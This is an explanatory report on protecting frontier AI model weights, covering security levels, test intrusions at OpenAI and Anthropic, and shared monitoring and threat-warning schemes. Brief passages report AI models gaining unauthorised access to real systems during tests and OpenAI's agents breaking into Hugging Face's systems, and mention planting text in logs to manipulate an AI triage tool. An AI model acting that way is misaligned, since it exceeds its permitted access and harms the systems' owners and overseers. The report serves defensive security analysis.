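# Pooled and government-provided security for the companies that hold frontier AI model weights

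## Who holds frontier model weights and why they might share security

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, train these models. They include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. This makes the file an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and few companies can afford or staff a defence against such a service alone.

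Two kinds of arrangement could spread the security work. A pooled service is a security function that several companies run or buy jointly, such as a shared team that monitors all their networks for intrusions. A government-provided service is work a state agency does for private companies, usually for free, such as testing their defences or warning them about specific hacking groups. American defence contractors and energy companies already use both. Whether AI labs could do the same depends on what they have to protect and how much of that protection an outsider can provide.

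### What a copied file gives away

A modern AI model turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on vast quantities of text, code and images adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs become useful. The final numbers are the weights. The best-known study of weight security, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes them as the learnable parameters that training on massive data sets yields. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote that study, says weights "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

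Most of a model's cost comes before the weights file is finished, when the lab pays for researchers, data and long training runs on expensive chips. A thief who copies the file avoids that spending. The thief still needs chips to run the model and software that fits its design, but both cost far less than training. Further training can also remove the refusals that the lab built in, and the lab cannot switch the copy off or see how anyone uses it. The lab keeps its customers, its staff and its next model, so the theft of one file does not ruin it. The thief's gain and the lab's loss can therefore differ widely.

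The large size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the servers that store the file can send out no more than one megabit per second in total, the copy takes about three months, and the security team has that long to notice. Such a limit does little to protect a password or a research idea, which takes up almost no space.

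RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with research ideas, the methods labs use to train better models. Another reason these need a different defence is that they are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, whereas weights are a single digital object that a company can lock away. One employee can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation.

A weight holder is any organisation that stores a usable copy of a frontier model's weights. The lab has copies on the machines that train the model, on those that run it for customers, and in backups. Cloud providers hold copies when a lab runs its model in their data centres. Some customers, such as government agencies, may run a copy on their own closed networks. The term excludes the much larger number of companies that only send questions to a model over the internet, and it has little bearing on developers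 who publish their weights for anyone to download. Each additional holder gives an attacker another place to try, which is why RAND's first recommendation is that labs keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems. A security scheme that covered the labs but not the cloud providers would leave the providers' copies exposed.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the full study from 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways of getting at weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building. They then sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and estimated how likely each group was to succeed with each method. An amateur, for example, has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model. For the best-resourced state the figure is more than 80 per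 cent. To each group of attackers corresponds a security level, or SL, which is a set of measures meant to stop that group:

| Level | Attacker that the level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with small budgets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders who abuse their access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by states with leading hacking capabilities |
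| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from 2026, defines SL5, the highest level, only as security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. RAND intended all five levels as guidelines rather than a compliance regime, so a lab's rating is an assessor's judgement without official standing.

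A well-run technology company already has strong login checks, a security team and outside testers, but SL4 and SL5 call for measures that such a company has never needed. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the labs' practices, names cutting systems off from external networks, tighter control of the supply chain, and fewer employees with access. Each conflicts with how a lab works, because customers reach the models through the internet, the hardware and software come from suppliers worldwide, and researchers want to alter the models constantly.

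SL5 goes further, and no lab can simply buy it, however much money it has. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, listed the missing pieces in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They include tamper-resistant chips that do not leak readable signals, staff screening like the nuclear industry's, and tests in which government hackers use flaws that nobody else knows about. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could make full use of frontier systems while defending them against a state's highest-priority operation, and that the United States would be years away from such protection even if it needed it tomorrow. RAND also included measures at the top of its scale that were not yet feasible in 2024.

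### How well the labs protect weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters' summary, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes a similar judgement from Rosen, who said on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Since SL3 is the level that should withstand insiders, a lab just short of it may be vulnerable to a dishonest employee as well as to a foreign state.

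The strongest support for the rating comes from one of the companies, Anthropic, which acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers who use advanced methods. It said that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that it believed no leading developer had yet reached the required level. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, although the remark about its competitors softens the admission.

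Two test intrusions in 2026 showed how outsiders can get into the labs' ordinary systems. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a software-testing firm, began at OpenAI's public developer forum. According to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*, they exploited a flaw connected with Discourse, the forum's software, through which OpenAI staff could sign in to their ChatGPT accounts. Users can link these accounts to email, the messaging service Slack and GitHub, where companies store code, so one account can give access to many other systems. The researchers had little success with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but when Anthropic released Opus 5, they switched to it and had a working attack in about three hours. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, from September, quotes the team as saying it went from first discovery to OpenAI's code repository in under 72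 hours. OpenAI confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP and said it had fixed the flaws.

In October, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post's account of 26 October, reports that Cathedral's staff worked on Anthropic's own software for several days without success. They then set AI agents on the business software that Anthropic buys from other firms, and in less than 12 hours the agents had found routes to meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company also said that its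 monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Both companies had an interest in how the story came out. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and profits from alarm. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, thought them serious, and said Anthropic could have done better.

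Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reached model weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) takes this as a sign that each lab is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that runs payroll and sales on the same software as any ordinary business. The distinction is useful, but the tests are only weak evidence of how well the weights are protected. Hacktron went no further than it needed to prove its point, and Cathedral said it kept its access to a minimum. A foreign intelligence service with the access either team had would have kept going.

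The record of real attacks has a similar gap. In 2023 an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. Digital Trends reports that the intruder did not reach the systems that held the company's code, and that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that no user or partner data had been stolen. The company also believed that the intruder was a single person with no ties to a foreign power. More recently, hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, in a wave of attacks on AI companies' software suppliers. Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* cites Google's finding that hackers linked to North Korea carried out one of the largest attacks in that wave.

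None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier model's weights, and OpenAI said no weights were stolen in the incident involving a recording device found in one of its meeting rooms in October 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but the public record would look the same if a skilled intelligence service had copied weights undetected, or if a victim had kept a theft private, as OpenAI did with an incident in 2023.

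### Whether labs need outside help

The economic argument for outside help is that a lab weighs the cost of a security measure against its own expected loss from theft and leaves out the losses of others. If a theft would cost the lab L and others E, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by d is worth d × L a year to the lab and d × (L + E) to society. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $3 billion and others $10 billion. The lab declines the measure because it is worth only $60 million a year to the lab, although it is worth $260 million to society.

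Nobody knows the size of E, but it could be large. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which would not reduce the lab's peacetime profits. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though Daily Sabah notes that officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. Theft could also narrow a government's later choices. Lebanon24, summarising a Vox article, reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that leaked models and methods could let competitors continue development that others had judged too dangerous.

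Competition also discourages labs from improving their security. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes Rosen as saying that stronger protection would slow the tuning and improvement of models and have a real economic cost. A lab that strengthens its protection alone falls behind the others. All of them might accept the same delay if it applied to everyone, but none has a reason to go first. David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, told Vox that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough, and that the pressure remained even though security had improved.

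Labs also cannot buy some security knowledge, whatever their budget. Rosen wants labs to have access to classified threat assessments. Nevo points out that the US government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology, and that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced methods of state hackers.

Sceptics can reply that the labs are rich, skilled and highly motivated. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* describes Anthropic's planned share sale as probably the largest in history. Greg Brockman of OpenAI argues in *The Defender's Window* that AI gives defenders new ways to find and repair weaknesses, and the labs have the best tools first. They also have a strong reason to protect the weights, which are their most valuable property. Anthropic has looked for its own failures and published them in *Improving our alignment and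 security efforts* (2026), which recounts three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

These points weaken the case for subsidising the largest labs, but not the case for helping a smaller developer that has a dangerous model and a modest security team. They also do not answer the argument about harm to others, because a company has reason to protect its property only up to what it is worth to the company. Skill also has limits. In Brockman's own example, OpenAI's AI agents broke through the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026.

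Shared services, however, would meet only part of the need for help. They can lower costs and pass on secret knowledge, but a lab that joins one still faces competitors who spend less on the security it doesn't cover. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches, drawing on interviews and on seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated voluntary collaboration between government and industry low for security but favourable for the burden it imposes, and government-enforced standards high for security but unfavourable for burden. These ratings are judgements, since no AI regime yet exists to measure, but they suggest that voluntary services would need to be combined with some form of obligation.

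### Which tasks others can take on

Mitch and colleagues see room for collaboration on standards, intelligence, attack testing and staff vetting. Companies could also share monitoring, because a security operations centre, the team that watches a network around the clock, can read logs from several companies at once. An outsider can do all of these tasks by supplying information or a judgement. When attackers exploit a flaw in widely used business software, like the ones Cathedral found, a warning from one victim can protect every other customer of the same supplier.

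Other tasks require the power to change the holder's systems, such as deciding who may open the weights file, installing repairs and capping the traffic that leaves the servers. An outside body with that power over several labs would become the most attractive target in the industry, and every administrator it added would go against RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. The government or an industry body can still write guidance for these tasks and check the results.

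| Security task | Can holders share it? | What an outside body can do | What each holder must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Yes | Collect warnings and pass them on | Search its own systems and act on the warning |
| Attack testing | Yes | Supply testers and methods that labs lack | Grant permission and repair what the testers find |
| Monitoring | Largely | Watch the logs of several companies for common patterns | Supply the logs, investigate alarms and shut intruders out |
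| Staff vetting | In part | Check backgrounds against records that employers cannot see | Decide whom to hire and watch for misuse of access |
| Standards | Yes | Write common rules and audit against them | Meet the rules |
| Access control | No | Publish guidance and test the controls | Keep copies few and decide who can reach them |
| Patching | No | Warn of flaws and press suppliers for repairs | Install repairs on its own machines |
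| Limits on outgoing data | No | Advise on design and try to get past the limits | Set the limits and enforce them wherever weights are stored |

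## Shared security monitoring across companies

Large companies usually run their own security operations centre (SOC). A shared SOC monitors several organisations at once, so its analysts can compare activity across them. This helps because hackers who target one company in a sector often use the same tools against others in it. American electric utilities, Danish energy companies and American universities all use shared monitoring, as do US state and local governments through the Multi-State ISAC.

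### From sensor to response

Monitoring begins on each member's own network. Sensors record traffic, usually where the network meets the internet, and logs record activity on individual machines, such as who signed in and when. OmniSOC, the universities' centre, requires four kinds of record from each member: connections between the campus and the outside world, alerts from intrusion-detection software, domain name look-ups, and logs from the most critical computers. Sign-in records and records of traffic between machines inside the network are useful but optional.

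A machine on the member's network collects and queues these records, and the centre retrieves them over an encrypted link. If the link breaks, the records stay in the queue until the connection is restored. Different products label the same facts differently, so the centre converts everything to one format before loading it into a searchable database. OmniSOC keeps the data for 30 days by default, so if its analysts learn of an intruder's internet address six weeks after the break-in, they can no longer search the records from when the intruder arrived.

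Software then compares each record with a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that link an event to a known attacker. OmniSOC's list combines outside intelligence with indicators its analysts have already acted on at any member. Matching is fast and takes little computing power, but it catches only attackers who reuse something already on the list.

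Comparing activity across member companies can catch some other attacks. Analysts look for alerts never seen before, sudden rises in familiar ones, and the same rare event at several members. They also search without waiting for an alert. For example, they look for machines that contact one outside address at regular intervals, as malicious software often does while it waits for instructions.

Most of the remaining alerts have a harmless explanation. In triage, an analyst checks each alert against what is normal for that member, drops the harmless ones and ranks the rest. The centre warns the affected member and gives the others the indicators. Somebody must then respond, by disconnecting a machine, cancelling a password or installing a patch. OmniSOC accepts only institutions that have assigned someone to deal with its alerts, although they can hire that person part-time from OmniSOC.

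### Watching a network and controlling it

Some centres receive only copies of members' data. Their analysts can warn a member but cannot act on its machines, so an overnight alert achieves nothing until someone at the member reads it. A centre can do more if members let it install an endpoint agent, a program that reports what each computer is doing and lets the centre's staff intervene. OmniSOC sells endpoint monitoring as an addition to its core service.

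| Design | What analysts can see | What they can do | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at the network's edge | Which machines contact which outside addresses, when, and how much data passes | Warn the member | Activity inside the network and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Copied logs from inside | Sign-ins, commands and file access, if the member records them | Warn the member in more detail | Whatever the member does not record |
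| Endpoint agent with control | Running programs and open files, almost as they happen | Disconnect a computer, stop a program or lock an account | Computers without the agent |

An endpoint agent is riskier for AI labs than for universities. Staff who can stop a program on a server can often start one there too, so a centre with agents on the weight servers of six labs would have a route to all six sets of weights. If the centre received only copied data, an intruder who broke into it could read the logs but could not use the centre to send commands to the labs' machines. The three precedents below are closer to a centre that receives copied data than to one that controls its members' machines.

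### CRISP and the American power grid

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) began as a project of the US Department of Energy and electric utilities. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), an industry body for exchanging threat warnings, has managed it since 2014. According to *E-ISAC Expands Key Cybersecurity Program*, an announcement from the grid reliability organisation NERC, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory installs monitoring equipment at each participating utility and supports the analysis. The utilities' data flows to the laboratory and the E-ISAC in near real time. Analysts examine it with unclassified and classified tools, then send alerts to the whole sector and, when necessary, brief individual utilities.

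CRISP gives utilities intelligence but does not defend their networks, so each utility must act on what it learns. An E-ISAC presentation describes the product as "Cyber Intelligence instead of Cyber Security".

Coverage has depended on what companies can pay. The Department of Energy's early count was more than 26 participating utilities. E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* describes plans for a cheaper version, informally called "CRISP Light", because many smaller utilities had stayed out, which industry officials attributed to the price. The programme still charges a fee, and E-ISAC (2026) lists it as open to oil and natural gas companies as well as electricity companies.

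In the original design, the sensors sat on utilities' business networks, where they could not directly observe tampering with the equipment that controls the flow of power. The Department of Energy (2020) announced a pilot that would link CRISP to Essence, a sensor that inspects traffic on those control systems. AI labs could leave a similar gap by sharing data from their email and office networks but not from the servers that hold the weights.

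The evidence that CRISP catches intruders is weak. The bodies that fund and run it describe its alerts as timely and its analysis as unavailable to utilities elsewhere, but they are judging their own programme. Their descriptions show that competing companies will send network data to a common analyst for years, but are much weaker evidence of how many intrusions the analyst finds.

### SektorCERT and the attacks of May 2023

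A better-documented case is SektorCERT, a Danish non-profit that monitors critical infrastructure, chiefly electricity, district heating and water. State of Green's *The cyber resilience of Danish critical infrastructure* dates its founding to April 2020 and names three trade associations and the national grid operator, Energinet, as contributors. The infrastructure companies own and fund it. In 2023 it had about 300 members, and Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks* (2023) reported that 270 sensors monitored their internet traffic. Its chairman has since put the number of sensors at more than 300 in IDA's recorded talk *Elnet-infrastruktur og SektorCERT*.

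On 25 April 2023 Zyxel, a Taiwanese manufacturer, announced a critical flaw in firewalls that many SektorCERT members used to protect their industrial control systems. An attacker could take over a firewall without a password by sending it a single packet. Zyxel had a patch ready, and on 1 May SektorCERT sent its members an extraordinary warning to install it, according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*, which quotes SektorCERT's report at length.

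Ten days later, attackers struck 16 energy companies at the same time and gained control of the firewalls at 11. The other five attempts failed, possibly because the attackers formatted the packets wrongly. The attackers copied each firewall's settings and user names, apparently to plan their next move. SektorCERT noticed the attack. It had no staff scheduled outside working hours, but its team worked through the afternoon and night with members and suppliers until all 11 firewalls were secure.

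Another series of attacks began on 22 May, when a sensor showed a member's firewall downloading software over an insecure connection. The attackers had added the firewall to Mirai, a network of hijacked machines, and were using it to flood targets in Hong Kong and the United States with traffic. Several companies went into island mode, cutting their outside connections and running in isolation. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* adds that victims could no longer monitor three remote sites and had to operate them by hand. In all, attackers got into 22 companies, but Danish consumers noticed nothing. When attempts surged after 30 May, members had already installed the patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*.

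SektorCERT credited its sensors, analysts and cooperation with members for preventing damage to Denmark's energy supply. The quick detection is well documented, and securing 11 companies in one night is a strong result. It is unknown whether the intruders would otherwise have cut anyone's power, because the team stopped them before their purpose became clear.

The centre saw no scanning in its data before 11 May, so it could not explain how the attackers had chosen their targets. The victims had not installed the patch despite the centre's warning of 1 May. CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023) attributes this partly to the cost of updates and partly to members not knowing that they owned the affected firewalls.

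Forescout, a security company, checked the account against its own data and disputed much of the interpretation. Its *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) concludes that the attacks of 11 May and those from 22 May were unrelated, and that the later ones were probably part of a criminal campaign against unpatched firewalls everywhere. Forescout's decoy devices recorded 12 very similar attacks between 24 and 26 May, and later waves hit decoys whether or not they were Zyxel products. Forescout also raised the possibility that intruders had entered the later victims' firewalls during the first attacks and gone unnoticed.

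SektorCERT and Forescout also differ over Russia's possible role. On 24 May SektorCERT found one packet, among billions, that a member's network had sent to an internet address associated with Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. SektorCERT said it could neither confirm nor deny Sandworm's involvement. Forescout called the link "very thin", because a criminal network had used the same address and by July the address probably belonged to an ordinary storage device.

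Forescout sells network monitoring, so it also profits from the idea that monitoring matters. Its criticism is still credible because it published the supporting data and agreed with SektorCERT that the sensors had detected the attacks quickly.

Smaller sites remain a weak point. SektorCERT examined an attack on Poland's energy sector, and its chairman believes the hackers entered through small installations with weak passwords and missing updates, according to Dagens PS's *Solcellerna på taket kan vara hackarens väg in*. Denmark's security law for the energy sector covers only operators that handle more than 25 megawatts. A monitoring scheme for the largest AI labs would have a similar gap if it left out smaller companies that store the same weights.

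### OmniSOC and the price of a night shift

Five American universities (Indiana, Northwestern, Purdue, Rutgers and Nebraska–Lincoln) launched OmniSOC in 2018. It is based at Indiana University and also serves research facilities, regional networks and part of the US Department of Agriculture. In an undated set of slides, it reports an average of more than 17.2 billion events a day across all members, or about 200,000 a second.

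The slides also give an unusually clear account of the costs. OmniSOC estimates that a university would spend about $689,000 in the first year to build its own centre:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Servers, storage and software | $67,000 |
| Four security engineers, with tax and benefits | $572,280 |
| Training | $50,000 |
| Total for the first year | $689,280 |

A typical member pays OmniSOC between $81,000 and $98,000 for monitoring. Members that also hire a part-time security specialist, often for the first year, pay another $41,000 to $83,000. The highest total, $181,000, is about a quarter of the do-it-yourself cost.

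OmniSOC drew up this comparison to attract members, but its estimate for a separate centre is, if anything, low. Four engineers covering all 168 hours of the week would each work 42 hours, almost always alone, with nobody to cover illness or holidays. A shared centre saves money by splitting the cost of those shifts among many members.

The results of shared monitoring are harder to judge. OmniSOC promises "herd immunity", in which analysts learn from an attack on one member how to protect the rest. Its staff presented one success in EDUCAUSE's *Cyberpioneers* (2020), a conference session about a series of real intrusions "so textbook that it looked like a penetration test". This is a single case reported by the people who handled it, and textbook intrusions should be the easiest for a shared centre to find.

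Rich Graves, a practitioner who had worked with the model, wrote on a university mailing list (*Security Operations Center Management*, 2021) that a shared centre gives steady cover whatever the local emergencies, while local experts do best where the problem requires local knowledge. He recommended having both. Of the five founders, only Indiana appears on OmniSOC's current list of members. The list does not include reasons, and universities can leave because of price or because they have built their own teams, so this is weak evidence against the service. It does suggest that large members may not need a shared centre forever.

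### The value of six pairs of eyes

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows the attraction for AI labs. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service runs a campaign against six labs, and that each lab has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that all six miss it is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or 26 per cent. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent.

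This benefits a lab that missed the campaign only if the warning arrives before the thief has finished. Call the chance of that t. A given lab then learns in time either by noticing for itself or, failing that, from one of the other five, who together have a 67 per cent chance:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.67 × t.

If every warning arrives in time, the lab's chance is 74 per cent. If half do, it is 47 per cent, and if none do, it is the 20 per cent the lab has on its own. The attackers of 11 May 2023 hit all 16 companies at once, which pushed t, the share of warnings that arrive in time, towards zero. SektorCERT said this made information sharing useless for prevention, although its sensors still helped it to find the victims and limit the harm.

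The 74 per cent figure also holds only if the labs' chances of detecting the attacker are independent. If all six use the same detection software and the attacker has found a way around it, they will probably all miss the attack. Labs would gain more from partners whose defences differ from their own.

Pooling raw data can work better than pooling conclusions, because analysts may recognise a pattern that no lab noticed. If each of 1,000 kinds of rare but usually harmless event had a 1 per cent chance of occurring at any one lab on a given day, six labs that investigated every event would face an average of 60 alarms a day between them. A centre that raised an alarm only when the same kind of event occurred at three or more labs on one day would raise one by chance about once every seven weeks. Analysts would still need to rule out shared causes, such as a software update that sets off the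 same event everywhere at once.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even accurate software produces many false alarms when it screens a large volume of data. If it screens 10 million events a day and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them, analysts face 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If there is also a real alarm that day, an analyst who has just closed many harmless ones may close it too.

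At OmniSOC's volume the same error rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms a day. To keep that number to 1,000, the software could raise a false alarm on no more than one in every 17 million events. Centres therefore filter events in stages, group related alerts and suppress those with known causes. Each stage also adds a chance of discarding evidence of a careful intruder.

AI could take over much of the early triage. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that AI will serve as a first line of defence but finds that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings. It also warns that attackers can use carefully worded text to make an AI defence disclose proprietary information. In a shared centre, an intruder could plant such text in one lab's logs to extract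 another lab's data. Any AI model that reads the logs should therefore work on one member's data at a time.

### A version for AI labs

A shared monitoring centre for labs would need better data about the weights than an ordinary security operations centre collects. The most useful source is a record of every attempt to open a weight file: the time, the account or program, the machine, the share of the file read, and who approved it. If the lab encrypts the weights, the system that releases the decryption key can produce these records, since nobody can use the file without the key. The lab should send a copy of each record to the centre as soon as the system writes it, so that if an intruder or dishonest administrator later erased the lab's own logs, they would no longer match the centre's copy. The centre should also treat it as an alarm if any machine suddenly stops sending records.

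Limits on outgoing data make this record more valuable because they give the centre time to notice a theft. Under the cap of one megabit per second described earlier, a thief can remove only about 1 per cent of a one-terabyte file each day. If the centre notices within a week, less than 8 per cent of the file will have been taken. The lab would set and enforce the cap on its own equipment. The centre would receive outgoing data totals for each group of servers, and an alert whenever anyone raised or disabled the cap. Cloud providers would have to send the same records for the copies of the weights they store.

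Rivals could also learn a good deal from such records. The size of a weight file reveals the size of the model, a burst of new files marks the end of a training run, and project names hint at research plans. The universities behind OmniSOC faced a milder version of the problem. EDUCAUSE Review's *OmniSOC* credits their more than 25 years of cooperation on security and the data-sharing agreements they had signed before the centre existed. AI labs compete for customers, staff and scientific priority, so they would need technical barriers in place of that trust.

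The simplest way for a lab to limit what the shared monitoring centre learns is to send it less data. The centre doesn't need model inputs or outputs, source code, messages or research documents. A lab can report the percentage of a weight file that someone read instead of the number of bytes, and replace the names of staff, machines and projects with codes that only the lab can reverse. Generating these codes requires a secret key. Without one, an analyst could compute the code for every IPv4 address, the older and still common type of internet address, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them, and then match the results to the codes in the lab's reports.

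If each lab uses different codes, the centre cannot link internal events across labs, but it has little need to. Analysts must compare outside addresses, file fingerprints and attack methods, which labs can share unaltered once they have removed their customers' details.

In a stricter design, the logs stay at each lab. The centre sends every lab the same question, such as whether any machine has contacted a particular address in the past 90 days, and software at the lab returns only the answer. This protects research data well, but analysts can find only what they know to ask about, so they cannot spot an unfamiliar pattern across all six labs. A reasonable compromise is to pool alerts and traffic summaries from the labs' ordinary business systems, and to use local searches for the systems that hold research and weights.

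The centre should store the data it receives from each lab separately, under a separate key. Most analysts would be assigned to a single lab, while a small group would compare alerts across labs after removing details that identify the source. Each lab should be able to inspect a record of every search of its data. The operator should be neither a lab nor a cloud provider that sells AI models. CRISP's use of a national laboratory is one model. CSIS proposes another for a national breach-tracking system, which a federal agency would design before handing routine data collection to a new, federally funded non-profit research centre.

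Participation would remain a problem. Mitch and colleagues observe that voluntary collaboration in general improves security only in targeted areas and among the firms that take part.

### Intruders with valid access

Shared monitoring works best against attackers who use something unusual, such as a malicious file or a known malicious network address. Skilled intruders try to avoid this by stealing an employee's password and then using the administrator tools already on the network, which security specialists call "living off the land". This leaves no strange file to match, and each command may be one that real administrators type every day.

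In October 2022, Sandworm used the victim's own control system to trip circuit breakers at substations in Ukraine. Forescout's *Analysis of energy sector cyberattacks in Denmark and Ukraine* judges that the main benefit to the attackers was stealth, because defenders commonly lack ways to detect misuse of built-in tools. An intruder at an AI lab could similarly copy weights with the command that engineers use to move them between data centres. A well-resourced state can also use new internet addresses for every target, which leaves a shared monitoring centre little to compare across companies.

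Some clues remain, such as an account signing in from a new place, opening files that its owner has never needed or running commands in an unusual order. To recognise these, an analyst must know what the owner normally does, which is the local knowledge that Graves thought a shared centre lacked.

Insiders are even harder to detect. An engineer who maintains the weight servers reads the files as part of the job, and probably knows which alarms exist and how to avoid triggering them. If the engineer copies the weights onto a portable drive, a sensor at the network's edge records nothing. Pooling data from six labs does not help either, because a lone insider works at one of them and leaves no trace at the other five. The lab's chance of noticing the theft is then the 20 per cent it would have alone, or less.

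The lab can improve those odds by making it rare for people to read the weight files. If 200 engineers each open the files five times a day, a theft looks like one more read among 1,000 legitimate ones. If the lab instead lets only approved programs read the files, and requires a second person's consent for the few exceptions, human reads might fall to two or three a week. A shared centre could then check each one by phoning the lab's security staff.

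## Passing threat warnings between intelligence agencies and labs

A shared monitoring centre has only the data that its members' systems record. Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch the attacker by intercepting messages, breaking into the servers that hackers use or recruiting someone who knows their plans. An agency may therefore know that a foreign service plans to steal a lab's weights before the lab's own sensors detect anything. It then has to warn the lab in time to act, without exposing how it found out.

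### Strategic, operational and tactical warnings

Mitch and colleagues sort threat information by the decisions it supports. Strategic warnings concern long-term risk, operational warnings describe a particular campaign, and tactical warnings help a security team find an attack that may already be under way. The examples here are invented:

| Kind | Example for a lab | Who uses it | What they can do |
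|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A foreign intelligence service has made frontier model weights one of its main targets | Executives and the board | Bring forward spending on stronger defences |
| Operational | A hacking group is posing as recruiters and sending AI engineers job offers with malicious files attached | Security managers | Warn engineers and block that type of file |
| Tactical | The group's software reports to a certain internet address, which it began using on Monday | Analysts | Search the logs for the address and isolate any machine that contacted it |

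A strategic judgement may stay accurate for years, but an internet address used by a hacking group can be out of date within hours. Warnings often combine more than one kind of information. In October 2024, American agencies described how Iranian hackers were guessing passwords in bulk to get into critical infrastructure. The warning was operational, but it also listed fixes for companies to make. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already using. This tactical information helps a lab decide which patches to install first.

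One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would guide executives. Such assessments could matter a good deal for weight security because they can change how much a lab is willing to spend on it. In the earlier invented example, a lab declined a $100 million measure that was worth only $60 million to it. If a briefing convinced the board that theft was twice as likely as it had assumed, and that the measure would therefore prevent twice as much expected loss, the measure would be worth $120 million and the lab would buy it. A board will want good evidence before it doubles its estimate.

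### From secret report to log search

Mitch and colleagues drew the path of a single warning, using a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software:

1. An intelligence agency learns that the campaign is targeting AI labs and writes a tearline, a version of its secret report that leaves out the sources so that people without clearances can use it.
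2. The agency sends the tearline to a lead federal agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams.
3. Each lab searches its records for the indicators of compromise in the tearline, such as the address that sent the messages, and investigates any match.
4. Each lab reports the result to the lead agency, even if it found nothing.
5. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the details that identify each lab and returns the findings to the intelligence agencies.
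6. The intelligence agencies provide further details to the labs that found matches.

The last step probably has to run through the lead agency as well, because the intelligence agencies receive the findings without the labs' names.

Replies from labs that found nothing are useful too. Suppose that the agencies think there is a 30 per cent chance that the group got into a given lab, and that a search would find traces 80 per cent of the time if it had. If the lab searches and finds nothing, the chance that it has an undetected intruder falls to

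(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 per cent.

If the lab never replies, the estimate stays at 30 per cent, and the agencies cannot tell whether the lab is safe, careless or compromised.

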